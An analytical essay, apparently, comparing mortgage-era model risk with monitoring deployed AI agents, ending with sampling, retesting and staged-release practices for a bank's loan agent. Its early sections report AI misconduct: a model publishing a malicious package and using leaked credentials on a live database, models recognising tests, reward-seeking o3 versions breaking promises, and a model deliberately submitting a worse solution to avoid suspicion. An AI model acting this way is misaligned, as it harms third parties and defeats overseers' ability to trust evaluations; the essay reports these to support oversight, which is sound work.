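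In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently run by security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

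Anthropic thinks its training may have encouraged the conclusion that an environment is simulated, because many of the training environments are simulations. If only 1 in 10,000 past environments had been real, even evidence 100 times as likely to appear in a real environment as in a simulated one would raise the probability that the current environment is real to only about 1 percent. Default models had the same trouble with house prices, which had rarely fallen in their data.

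But unfamiliar conditions can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1 percent of it as real in its reasoning. Anthropic suspects that the model's own earlier steps led it to continue. In replays, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came right before the model's next step, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder.

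Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. The company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated behavior this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Random hold-out samples of old loans likewise left out the conditions in which the credit models later failed. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs.

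These percentages don't measure how often such harm would occur in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The real incidents happened in hacking exercises that ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

### Models that recognize tests

The newer models took harmful actions in the simulated exercise only after stating, correctly, that it was a simulation. The result is hard to interpret because they might have behaved better on the real internet, or made the same mistake as Mythos 5.

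In the system cards they publish with new models, developers now report how often the models recognize tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity as well as its written output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that system card, reports such signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Internal activity alone indicated awareness in 6.5 percent of individual conversation turns, while the written output mentioned it in only 1.1 percent. Another 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous. Reading only the output would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

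A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes results from a later Anthropic system card on coding tasks where models were especially likely to exploit the grader. About 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, but this awareness affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

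The difficulty is that a test measures the first of these probabilities, while a developer needs the second:

P(failure | task, test) and P(failure | task, real use)

If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, statisticians can usually be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That limit applies to deployment only if the model is as likely to fail there as in the tests. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, running a million more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of how often it fails when tested.

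### Pursuing the grade instead of the goal

Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model's behavior.

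In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. Both sets put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership preferred honesty. The other reversed the two preferences. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

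The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. The late version broke its promise most often when its developers supposedly wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, such as quotation marks, though the trend varied from test to test.

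Before 2008, lenders maintained the credit scores that investors could check but neglected soft information about borrowers, which investors couldn't verify. A grader that checks only whether a model's program passes its tests leaves a similar gap, because the model can make the tests pass in ways the developer never wanted.

But lenders responded to a financial incentive, which a regulator could try to change by making them keep part of the risk. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so nobody at OpenAI had to want the model to follow its grader. Defaults also eventually exposed the bad loans, whereas a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward may keep getting high scores. More training of the same kind would then not reveal the problem.

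The experiment doesn't show that the publicly released o3 model would break promises this often, since the versions tested lacked safety training and the researchers had planted false beliefs in them. But there is some evidence from other models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of a Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

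### When many users share one model

An error does more damage when many organizations make it at once. If ten banks each have a 5 percent chance of using a badly wrong model, and their models fail independently, the chance that more than half are wrong together is about 3 in a million. If they all use the same model, that chance rises to 5 percent, even though each bank's own risk is unchanged. Rating agencies underestimated a similar risk when they assumed that mortgage pools would mostly fail separately.

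Researchers call the widespread use of one model, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes the theory. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can be the best choice for each user and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would. One reason is that an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects can try another, but this won't help if both lenders use the same model.

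Different companies' models may also make similar mistakes, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were known. It measured each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

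Zero is the wrong baseline for those correlations, even though they look very high. If half the events happened, two people who independently picked every probability at random would have an error correlation of 0.75, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. The raw correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw, though this doesn't mean that the models were guessing. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of monoculture depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one compares.

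Financial authorities are also concerned about shared suppliers. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from the largest economies, reported that financial firms depend heavily on a few AI suppliers that would be hard to replace (FSB, 2025). It also warned that this dependence and the market correlations it had identified are hard to monitor, because data are limited and the systems keep changing. In a letter mainly about AI and cyberattacks, published in August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called for critical outside suppliers to become more resilient (FSB, 2026).

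These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of AI errors spreading between banks. Canadian regulators use the July 2024 global IT outage as an example of dependence on a few suppliers, and Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. Everyone notices an outage, but if a shared model keeps running while underestimating risk, its users may take much longer to find out, and they may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

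Sharing a model also has advantages. Epic could offer its improved sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals at once, and local tuning gave each hospital a somewhat different version. If each hospital had built its own model, their mistakes might have been more varied but also more numerous.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many AI tasks lack an outcome as clear as a loan default, which a lender can count from payment records. Even the definition of sepsis is open to dispute. The researchers at Michigan Medicine used a different one from Epic, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Wong and colleagues point out that their definition relied partly on doctors' orders for tests and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so the model can influence the outcome used to judge it.

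Measured performance also depends on what researchers count. At Emory Healthcare, the new sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction during the stay. An essay or a piece of legal advice may have no agreed answer. Anthropic used other AI models to classify much of the behavior in its investigation, and it trusts their comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. Without reliable outcomes, a developer can't calculate anything like the expected-versus-actual error.

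Errors in deployed AI can show up much sooner than errors in a model that predicts loan defaults, which could take two years to show in full. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes for the sepsis system were known in 3 to 14 days, so a hospital could correct it far faster than a lender could correct a default model. But harm that happens quickly can still go unnoticed for months. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in its first search.

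The most advanced AI models have short working lives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, and GPT-6 Astra became the company's top model eight weeks later, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports. OFHEO, by contrast, used the same weights until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. Frequent replacement makes outdated weights less of a problem, but each new model has almost no track record, and results from the old one may not apply to it. Predictive systems can last much longer. Hospitals still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025 had a seven-year-old system.

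Finally, a credit model does not react to being tested. A logit model gives the same probability for the same inputs, whether they come from a validator or a real application. Before 2008, only the lenders and borrowers adapted. A general-purpose model, however, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Højmark and colleagues found this even in tests designed to detect reward-seeking. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

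## Which monitoring and stress-testing practices carry over to deployed AI?

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent 20,000 consumer loan applications a month. The agent reads pay slips and bank statements, asks applicants for missing documents and recommends whether to lend. A serious error might be misreading someone's income, refusing an applicant who met the bank's rules, or sending one applicant's documents to another. Repayment records would eventually reveal some of the bad approvals, but they would never reveal a wrongful refusal, because the bank has no repayment record for a loan it didn't make.

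*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few validated methods. The report lists what practitioners find difficult and doesn't test which practices work. The mortgage crisis offers some evidence about which ones do, though not all the practices that would have helped a lender suit an AI agent.

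### Recording what the system was tested for

Rating agencies applied models built on traditional mortgages to interest-only and option loans. To avoid a similar mistake, a bank can record the conditions in which it tested an AI agent, such as loan types, languages, document formats and the version of the underlying model. It can then send any application outside those conditions to a person. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may also write down what an agent is not designed to do and what circumstances might require suspending it.

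Checking that inputs fall within the expected range carries over fully to an agent with a narrow job, but only in part to a general-purpose assistant. If an agent only handles car loans, software can easily check that an application is in English and for a car loan. A default model takes perhaps a dozen inputs, each with a known range, while an assistant's input includes anything a user writes or uploads, and nobody can list every strange request in advance.

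### When to test again

OFHEO promised to update its stress test but set no schedule, and the test's weights never changed. The bank could retest the loan agent every month, and also whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, or the type of customer it serves. The monthly retest is also needed because some changes come without notice.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for a recruiting firm. Human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. The agent's measured reliability moved noticeably even between the firm's three recorded updates. One possible reason is that a supplier can alter a model without changing its name. The researchers estimated how many weeks a test result stays useful:

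s = (D² − P₀) / q

D is the size of change the firm cares about, P₀ is the uncertainty right after a test (measured as a variance), and q is how much that uncertainty grows each week. If D is 0.2, P₀ is 0.01 and q is 0.003, the result is out of date after ten weeks, or after five if q is doubled.

For the interview agent, the answer was about five weeks with D set to the largest change seen around an update. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. Even so, the yearly review SR 11-7 called for would probably be too infrequent for an agent like this. Scheduled retesting therefore carries over in full, but at shorter intervals.

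Retesting doesn't always have to lead to retraining, and the evidence on when to retrain is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum found that a credit model performed most steadily when the lender updated it only after an alarm, but the margins of error for all the updating policies they tested overlapped.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A lender that compared predicted with actual defaults could have seen by the end of 2005 that the error was growing from one vintage to the next. An AI developer can similarly forecast how often a new model will misbehave and then count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write its own. An automated grader counted problems such as deceiving the user about the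 use of a tool. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations.

In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7.

Predicting the actual rate was harder. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, so their forecast was 95 percent too low. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. But across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Kiefer and Mayock's model of 2006 home-purchase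 loans did worse than assuming that nothing would change.

Misbehavior rates also varied while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. An average over the whole period would hide this variation, so the bank should compare forecasts with results by month, type of loan, language and group of applicants. Rajan and colleagues learned more by separating low-documentation from full-documentation loans than they could have from the total.

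Comparing forecasts with results carries over only in part, because it requires outcomes that can be counted. OpenAI's researchers used a grader for both the forecast and the result, so neither would include a problem the grader couldn't detect.

### Grading a sample when no outcome arrives

An auditor could find a hidden second lien before the borrower defaulted by comparing the loan file with outside records. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to have experts grade a random sample of its finished cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many failures in multi-agent systems leave no trace in standard monitoring tools.

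The sample therefore has to include cases that look fine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a mix of ordinary cases, flagged cases and known borderline ones. If the bank reviewed only the cases its automated checks flagged, it would miss any mistake those checks share with the agent. It should estimate the error rate from the randomly chosen cases alone, because flagged cases are probably worse than average.

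Reviewers also need to check how the agent reached its answer, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises. An agent might misread an applicant's income and still make the right recommendation because the loan was small. The same misreading could lead to a wrong decision on a larger loan.

Human graders can disagree widely. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. When the stricter one joined, the average score flattened even though the agent was improving. But that reviewer flagged critical failures in only 2 percent of interviews, compared with 5 percent for the other. If the loan agent's graders differed this much, a change of graders could make serious errors appear to double. To distinguish a change in graders from a change in the agent, the bank can have different graders score cases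 from the same batch and keep at least one grader from batch to batch.

Complaints are a rough outside check. Support tickets about the interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which agreed with the adjusted scores. Complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, because only some of the people who experience a failure complain.

### How many cases the bank would have to grade

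Suppose the agent makes serious errors in 1 percent of cases, and the bank wants to notice if that doubles. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real doubling. The number of cases it has to grade is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₀ at 1 percent and p₁ at 2 percent, n is about 790. The bank would expect about 8 errors in the sample if the error rate had not changed and 16 if it had doubled, and would raise an alarm at around 13.

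The next table assumes that a grader needs 15 minutes per case:

| Rise in the error rate | Cases to grade each month | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 200 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 20,000 hours |

One or two full-time graders could do the work in the first row. The second row would require grading 40 percent of all applications, and the third would take four months of applications even if the bank graded every one. If an error is that rare but serious, the bank can't rely on random samples to detect a change. It has to make the error impossible or limit the damage, for example by blocking the agent from sending documents to any address that isn't in the applicant's file.

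An increase in errors is also hard to detect in small groups. If 5 percent of applicants apply in Spanish, a random sample of 790 applications contains only about 40 in Spanish. The error rate in that group would have to rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent before the bank had an 80 percent chance of noticing. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, the bank would need to grade 790 of the 1,000 Spanish applications it receives each month. It could sample that many Spanish applications separately, or combine samples from several months and detect the increase later.

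A sample of 790 cases is enough only if the bank already knows the old error rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 1,800 cases in each period. Both figures are probably too low, because the formula treats errors as independent, and an agent that misreads one employer's pay slips will probably misread all of them.

### Tests the developer and the model don't know

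Because OFHEO published its model, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could see which risks required no extra capital. Similarly, an AI developer that knows the test questions can train a model to answer them without making it more reliable in general. Independent testers can prevent this by keeping some questions secret.

Keeping a test secret isn't enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and about 5 percent of replies written in simulated deployments. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

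The bank's validators could therefore mix invented applications with real ones, without telling the team that runs the agent which are which. The invented applications would need believable documents, and staff would have to remove the fake files before the bank paid out any money.

Outside testers have less realistic material. OpenAI checked whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time. This is better than guessing, but it is weak support for a decision to release a model.

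Undisclosed, independent tests carry over only partly to deployed AI, because the system may detect that it is being tested and the company under test usually owns the most realistic data.

### Testing conditions the records don't contain

Just as lenders could have tested their models against an assumed fall in house prices, a bank could test the agent with a wave of forged pay slips, a credit bureau that stops responding halfway through an application, or documents containing hidden instructions to the agent. This works better for AI in one respect, because the bank can put the agent in the situation and watch what it does, while a lender had to guess how borrowers would react to falling prices.

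The simulation has to be realistic, which is difficult when the agent uses other software. In a further experiment on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had an AI model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. A second model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

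Testers also need to decide when they have looked long enough for failures nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat this as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below some limit u. In the simplest version, each session multiplies the money by

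1 + λ(u − f)

where f is 1 if the session reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With u at 10 percent and λ at 0.5, the money grows by 5 percent after a session with nothing new and shrinks by 45 percent after a new failure. As long as the true chance is 10 percent or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Testers who see the money pass $20 can therefore stop with 95 percent confidence. They can also check after every session without weakening that guarantee.

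On records of real coding agents, the full method needed about 3,045 sessions on average to get the chance of a new kind of failure below 10 percent. A 10 percent limit is loose for an agent that handles 20,000 applications a month. The guarantee assumes that the test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as later use, or differ from it in a known way. The method can't cover situations that couldn't have appeared in any of the sessions, so the bank would still have to invent scenarios to test them.

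### Working back from a disaster

Before 2008, most senior bankers dismissed reverse stress tests, which start from a disastrous outcome and work back to what could cause it. In a reverse stress test of the AI loan agent, the bank might define disaster as losing $10 million to fraud. If the average loan is $10,000, that would take 1,000 fraudulent loans.

Suppose an AI agent can pay out loans without human approval, and criminals find a type of forged pay slip it always accepts. If they send 100 applications a day for $10,000 each, the bank reaches a $10 million loss limit in ten days. A monthly sample check could easily come too late. If the bank caps unreviewed payments at $200,000 a day, the same loss takes at least 50 days, which leaves time for at least one monthly check.

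This practice carries over to deployed AI unchanged. It doesn't require data on past outcomes or an estimate of how likely the fraud is, and it helps the bank choose the cap and the interval between checks. The case for it rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on a record of success.

### Allowing for growth into new uses

OFHEO's stress test left out future business, including the loans that later did the most damage to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. AI systems can expand into new uses even faster. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the number of interviews almost doubled between March and September, and the share for software jobs rose from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May. Referrals supplied 79 percent of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44 percent for those posted in August.

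If the bank knows the agent's error rate for each group, it can estimate the effect of a change in the mix of applicants. Suppose the agent makes serious errors on 0.5 percent of applications from salaried workers and 4 percent of those from the self-employed. If 10 percent of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 0.85 percent. If 40 percent are self-employed, it rises to 1.9 percent, even though the rate for each group is unchanged.

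This calculation fails for a use the bank has never tested, such as loans to small businesses. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversation they sampled, and that a more capable model may attract different uses. Some growth is also hard to see because, as Rao and colleagues report, employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers can't monitor.

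Predicting growth therefore carries over only in part, but the bank can stop the agent from accepting small-business applications until it has tested the agent on them, an option OFHEO didn't have.

### Staged release, limits and a fallback

Banks hold capital because their loss estimates may be wrong. Deployed AI also needs a margin for error. Capital could pay for some of an AI loan agent's mistakes, but it can't make a leaked document private again, so most of the margin has to come from limiting how much harm the agent can do before someone notices.

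The bank could release the agent in stages, with the first stage as large as the sample-size calculation suggests. If the agent handles 4 percent of applications for a month and staff grade all of them, the bank gets 800 cases, just enough for a good chance of detecting that the serious error rate is 2 percent rather than 1. At a 2 percent rate, about 16 applicants would suffer a serious error, compared with 400 if the agent had handled every application. Starting with 1 percent of applications would put fewer applicants at risk, but 200 cases would be too few to distinguish reliably between the two error rates. The bank should keep some limits in place even after a successful first stage, because the results don't show how the agent would perform in a recession that starts later.

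The bank can also limit the agent's authority. It might let the agent approve small loans and recommend decisions on larger ones, but require a person to agree before anyone is refused. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may consider whether a decision can be reversed. By that standard, a request for a missing pay slip needs less supervision than a payment.

The last part of the margin is a fallback. For more consequential uses, the OCC's framework suggests that banks may document and test how they would suspend a system and keep working without it. If a person needs an hour per application, replacing the loan agent would take about 125 full-time staff. A bank that had let those people go would have to stop lending whenever it suspended the agent, so its managers would have a strong reason to dismiss an alarm. A bank that also kept an older, tested version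 of the agent could have a usable fallback with fewer staff.

Managers should decide in advance which result will trigger a suspension. Some experts at NIST's workshops said it was unclear what an organization should do after it detects an anomaly. Zhang and Esposito use a simple model to show that a test is worth nothing if no result can change what the firm does. S&P's analysts found their model's error, but investors gained nothing from the discovery while the company kept using the model.

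### Cost, privacy, false alarms and false assurance

Participants at NIST's workshops often complained about cost. Grading 790 loan applications takes about 200 hours, which averages out to 36 seconds for each of the 20,000 applications the agent handles. A small lender with 1,000 applications a month would need to grade almost as many, so it would have to check most of its applications by hand. It might do better to combine several months of applications, or to use an agent that an independent party has already tested for several lenders.

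Automated graders can reduce the amount of human grading. Li and colleagues combined an AI grader with random human checks, which cut the number of human-graded sessions needed to reach their 10 percent limit from 3,045 to 896. But they had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045 to allow for the grader's mistakes. This is worthwhile when experts are expensive and test runs are cheap.

Privacy is harder to protect, since graders would have to read people's pay slips and bank statements. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. A bank couldn't exclude attachments, because reading them is much of the agent's job. It can hide names and account numbers, restrict who sees each file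 and delete the copies after grading, but grading would still intrude somewhat on applicants' privacy. Applicants may also be harmed if nobody checks the decisions made about them.

Too many alarms can lead staff to ignore all of them. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a monthly check has a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A bank that checks ten groups separately should expect about six false alarms a year. One remedy is to sort alarms by severity. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), fixed rules sent 243 of 10,453 findings to people and left the rest to automated monitoring, a 43-fold reduction. That reduction doesn't show whether the rules sent the right findings, so a bank that adopted such rules should have people grade a few of the other findings too.

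The most serious objection to monitoring is that it may make people too confident. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress test for 24 quarters, and at the NIST workshops one expert warned that organizations without enough AI specialists could have blind spots and be overconfident. Dropping the tests would leave a bank knowing even less, so it would be better to report how much each test could have missed. For example, with 790 graded cases, the loan agent's monthly check would miss a doubling of serious errors one time in five, and managers wouldn't know this if they saw only that the agent passed.
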